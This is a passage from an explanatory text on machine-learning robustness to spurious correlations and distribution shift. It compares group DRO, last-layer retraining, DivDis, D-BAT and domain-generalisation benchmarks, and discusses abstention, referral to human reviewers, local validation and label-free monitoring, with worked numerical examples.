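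The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a misleading clue to whether a comment is toxic.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
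| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO and needed group labels only for the small balanced set. A simpler method, ordinary training on a balanced subset of the data, reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. Most of the benefit on those two tasks therefore seems to come from balanced data, however the developer uses it. The simpler method reached only 68.9% on MultiNLI.

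The figures in brackets show that retraining lowers overall accuracy. About 1% of the CelebA pictures show blond men. If they are the worst group before and after retraining, then in 10,000 pictures the retrained network makes about 41 fewer mistakes on them and about 440 more on everybody else. Retraining would reduce the total number of mistakes only if blond men made up more than about 10% of the people in the pictures the network classified in use. A developer may still prefer it to keep one group from bearing most of the errors. The lost accuracy also suggests that these benchmarks contain some structural conflict, since a person's sex helps predict hair colour in the training data.

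Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures like Shah's, in which a digit and a second image both predict the class. When the second image was another digit or a piece of clothing, they could recover it from the network's features even though its predictions did not depend on that image at all. When the second image was a car or truck, recovery worked well only if the digit did not match the class in at least a few training pictures. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes lose important attributes before the last layer, and that fitting the new classifier to features from all the layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

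Retraining also helps only with the shortcut that no longer works in the balanced data. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects with random backgrounds. The network became better at recognising objects on unfamiliar backgrounds but improved only slightly on artistic renditions, where the background is not the main difficulty.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

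Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to identify the shortcut and label examples by it. Several methods try to avoid this by training two networks. The first is used to find examples that an ordinary network gets wrong, which often belong to the rare groups, and the second is trained with more weight on those examples.

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them for choosing settings, such as how much extra weight to give some examples. Just Train Twice, one of the best-known, has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when the developer chooses the settings using validation data with group labels. Without those labels, its accuracy is 40.6%, no better than ordinary training, according to the comparison in *SAGE* (2026). *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to pick the final version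 of every method it compared, including those that train without them. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should train on them instead of only using them for tuning.

Software can try to find the groups automatically. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reran several correction methods, including group DRO and last-layer retraining, with group labels from such software. Scores were generally lower than with the true labels, as expected when some labels are wrong.

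Reweighting is hardest when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested Learning from Failure, a two-network method, on two versions of Waterbirds. The method's worst-group accuracy was 79.1% when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures and 61.5% when it always matched. Group DRO cannot upweight the exceptions in the second version, because two of its four groups are empty.

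### Training models to disagree

Even if the labelled data contain no exceptions, unlabelled data from the place of use may contain some. The developer of the cow finder could download a thousand holiday photographs without knowing which show cows. A grass detector and a cow detector would give different answers on some of them, so she can use the photographs to train both detectors and then find out which is right.

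Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version of this DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

Σ fit(f_i) + λ₁ Σ MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ balance(f_i),

where f_i is the i-th head, fit is its ordinary loss on the labelled data, and λ₁ and λ₂ are settings. MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other and is zero if they are independent. The last term keeps a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label. When training ends, the developer labels the few pictures on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets most of them right.

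Lee and colleagues aimed for independence because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. In the two-weight example, suppose the inputs in use follow independent bell curves. Two models (1 − a, a) and (1 − b, b) then give independent predictions if

(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab = 0.

The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfies this, and so does the pair (0.8, 0.2) and (−1/3, 4/3). One labelled example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would be enough to identify the better model in either pair, but in the second pair that model has an error of 0.08. Training for disagreement gives the developer distinct rules to choose from, but it does not guarantee that one of them is perfect.

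On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training, DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Averaging two independently trained networks gave 34.8%, and choosing between them with the same labelling step gave 36.0%. Both networks had presumably learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice. DivDis used 16 labels from the target data by default, but on two tasks with a perfect shortcut, four labels were enough for it to beat two other methods that used 128.

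DivDis reached only 55.0% on the original CelebA task when it was tuned without group labels. Just Train Twice reached 40.6% under the same restriction, while group DRO and last-layer retraining reach about 88% with labels. DivDis is therefore unlikely to replace those two methods for a developer who can label the groups.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another in a method called D-BAT. The first trains normally. The second has to fit the labelled data too, but for each unlabelled picture it also incurs the penalty

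−ln[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b],

where a and b are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to "cow". If both assign 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second assigns 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.20.

D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% in detecting breast cancer in tissue slides from a new hospital. It still reached 88.8% when the unlabelled slides came from a different hospital than the test slides. On Shah's digits and vehicles, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures showed cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. It made no clear difference on a collection of household objects in different visual styles.

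How well either method works depends on the mix of unlabelled pictures. If half the cows stand on grass and half the empty scenes show grass, a grass detector and a cow detector agree half the time, as independence requires. But D-BAT penalises agreement on every picture, so it would push the second model away from the right rule. D-BAT works best when the unlabelled pictures reverse the shortcut, with every cow off the grass and every empty scene showing grass. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that, in a simple two-input task, D-BAT learned the right rule only with reversed data, while a sequential version of DivDis learned it with balanced data. Without labels, a developer cannot easily tell which mix she has.

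Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut. If a model can easily tell which pictures are unlabelled, it can contradict the old rule on those and still follow it on the labelled ones. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of the method that needs no separate unlabelled data.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

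Developers often have neither group labels nor data from the place where the model will be used. They may have data from several sources, such as four hospitals, and want a model that works at a fifth. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation, and by 2020 they had proposed dozens of methods for it. That year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks using nine methods on seven image collections, withholding one source from training each time.

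No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When the researchers chose settings using held-out pictures from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best special method 67.2%. Group DRO, with each source as a group, averaged 65.5%. This does not contradict its results on Waterbirds, because the Waterbirds test contained the same four groups that the researchers had labelled in training, while the DomainBed test came from a source outside the training groups.

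Information about the hidden source helped more than any of the methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried using labelled pictures from the hidden source to choose between 20 versions of each model, which they do not consider a valid benchmark. On the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%, while the best special method without that help reached 49.3%. On digits with misleading colours, the method invariant risk minimisation rose from 51.8%, slightly below ordinary training, to 70.2%, far above it. The method could produce a good model, but the familiar data did not show which version was good.

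Newer comparisons mostly agree. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They describe the gains from eight special methods over ordinary training as marginal. That is fair for judging a speaker's sentiment, where the best method reached 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but too harsh for detecting motor faults from vibration and sound, where the best method reached 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%.

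A developer would not have known in advance which method to pick. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on the motors, slightly behind ordinary training. The eight methods averaged 73.2% on the motors, and all of them were far from the 99.9% that a network achieved after training on the target motors' operating conditions.

Some published gains shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. On the camera-trap pictures, one special method had a published accuracy of 56.4%, but *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reproduced it at 50.3%, compared with 49.0% for ordinary training. A difference in set-up could explain part of the drop. The choice of baseline also affects how large a gain looks. Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds was 60.0% in the 2019 study and 74.9% in the 2022 one, so a new method's gain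 would look about 15 points larger against the 2019 figure.

Such methods may also help larger pretrained models less. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave models a description of each picture's visual style, such as "a pencil sketch". Accuracy usually rose, but the largest models improved only marginally or not at all.

Methods designed to handle a change in data source can make a model rely more on a shortcut. A common approach makes the features of the training and target data similar. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that this can align the backgrounds instead of the objects. In its tests, which combined shortcuts with very little target data, some methods did worse than ordinary training.

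More varied training data help, as the 2026 speech study also suggested, but they can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues, who collected the 124 misleading correlations, fine-tuned two vision-language models on some of them and tested the models on others. Models trained on more correlations were more accurate on the unseen ones but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The researchers suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to do well on the ordinary pictures.

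### Averaging models and referring doubtful cases

Training cannot remove every weakness, so the developer also has to limit the damage in use. One option is to run several models and average them. Averaging the models with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) gave an error of 0.5 after the shift, compared with an average of 0.68 when picking one of the two at random. However, the combined model still gives half its weight to the misleading input.

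The disagreement between the two models is more useful than their average. Their predictions differ by

(0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂) − (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) = 0.6(x₁ − x₂),

and the error of the average on the same input is 0.5(x₁ − x₂). The inputs on which the models disagree most are therefore exactly the ones with the largest errors. Suppose the system declines to answer on the fifth of inputs with the most disagreement, which is called abstention. If the inputs follow bell curves, the average squared error on the rest falls from 0.5 to about 0.22.

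Real models can fail on the same cases, and disagreement between them can't reveal those failures. When D'Amour and colleagues altered hospital records, two models for predicting kidney injury dropped 2,717 warnings between them. Both models dropped 646 of these, so disagreement could have flagged at most the other 2,071.

Disagreement between models cannot reveal a shortcut they all share. For example, a small penalty on large weights brings every run of the two-weight pipeline close to (0.5, 0.5). Training models to disagree can help with this too. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five categories of picture, then tested them on unfamiliar categories. The ordinary groups often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT groups, which were trained to disagree, mostly gave probabilities below 0.7. On familiar categories, accuracy was 91.2% for the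 D-BAT groups and 92% for the ordinary groups.

When a system abstains, somebody else usually has to decide. If the model answers a share c of cases with error rate e, and people decide the rest with error rate h, the total error rate is

ce + (1 − c)h.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans a day and gets 60 wrong. It refers 100 doubtful scans to a specialist, including 30 that it got wrong. If the specialist gets 10 of the 100 wrong, the total falls from 60 mistakes to 40, in exchange for 100 specialist readings a day. If the 100 scans had been chosen at random, they would have included only six of the model's mistakes, and the specialist's 10 mistakes would have raised the total to 64.

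Referral therefore works only if the flagged cases include the model's mistakes and the person reviewing those cases does better than the model, unlike the remote assistant who misjudged the school bus. Referral also takes time, and there may be enough in a radiology department but not in a car approaching a pedestrian.

### Testing and monitoring on site

A hospital can also test a model on its own patients before relying on it, which is called local validation. The hospital doesn't need a theory about which shortcut the model uses. The main burden is labelling cases. If the model is about 90% accurate, 225 labelled cases are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about four percentage points. To get the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of patients, the hospital would need about 4,500 randomly chosen cases, unless it deliberately collected more from that group.

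Choosing the model that scores best on a local test makes it look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and luck moves each score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will then be about 1.9 points above that version's true accuracy on average. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a stress test has the same problem. Her model may handle those particular examples but not the change they were meant to represent. She can avoid misleading herself by holding back a second set of local cases and using it only once. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 evaluations on the held-out data source for a similar reason.

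Tests of this kind don't cover later changes, such as a new camera or a different routine for blood tests. Many monitoring systems try to detect such changes by comparing new inputs with old ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that these comparisons can be too sensitive, because inputs can change without making the model less accurate. In the two-weight example, if x₁ and x₂ both doubled but stayed equal, such a monitor would raise an alarm even though every model on the line would still be perfect.

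A monitor that checks one input at a time can also miss a large rise in error. Suppose two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1 both in training and in use, but they are equal to each other in training and independent in use. Each input looks the same on its own, yet the error of the model with weights (0.2, 0.8) rises from 0 to 1.28.

A monitor that compared the predictions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) would detect the change immediately, because the two never disagreed in training. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops this idea into a monitor meant to raise an alarm only when a shift has made the model worse. The paper notes that comparing the predictions of several networks can require fine-tuning a large network, which adds computation. A monitor without labels cannot detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same, as when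 a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis.

Checking a sample of the model's answers by hand covers that case, but it is slow. Suppose the error rate has risen from 5% to 10%. A check designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time needs about 220 cases for a 90% chance of detecting the rise. If staff check 20 cases a day, that takes 11 days. The delay matters little for a model that sorts photos, but a sepsis model could miss many patients in that time.

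### What standards require

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues wrote that stress tests were becoming an important part of evidence standards in medicine, economics, public policy and epidemiology. Some reporting standards, including ones for medical AI, already required tests on shifted data. These standards cover what a study should report, which is a weaker requirement than setting conditions for deploying a model.

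D'Amour and colleagues cite those standards for shifted tests, not for repeated training runs. More broadly, they recommend that developers explicitly test every required behaviour that the held-out test does not guarantee, and that they have flexible ways to steer a pipeline towards sound rules for each application.

A rule that required several training runs would have to specify how many. If one run in five produces a fragile model, five runs have a 67% chance of including at least one, and reaching a 95% chance takes 14 runs. Following such a rule would be expensive for a large model, and it would not reveal any shortcut that every run learns, such as relying on the digits in Shah's pictures.
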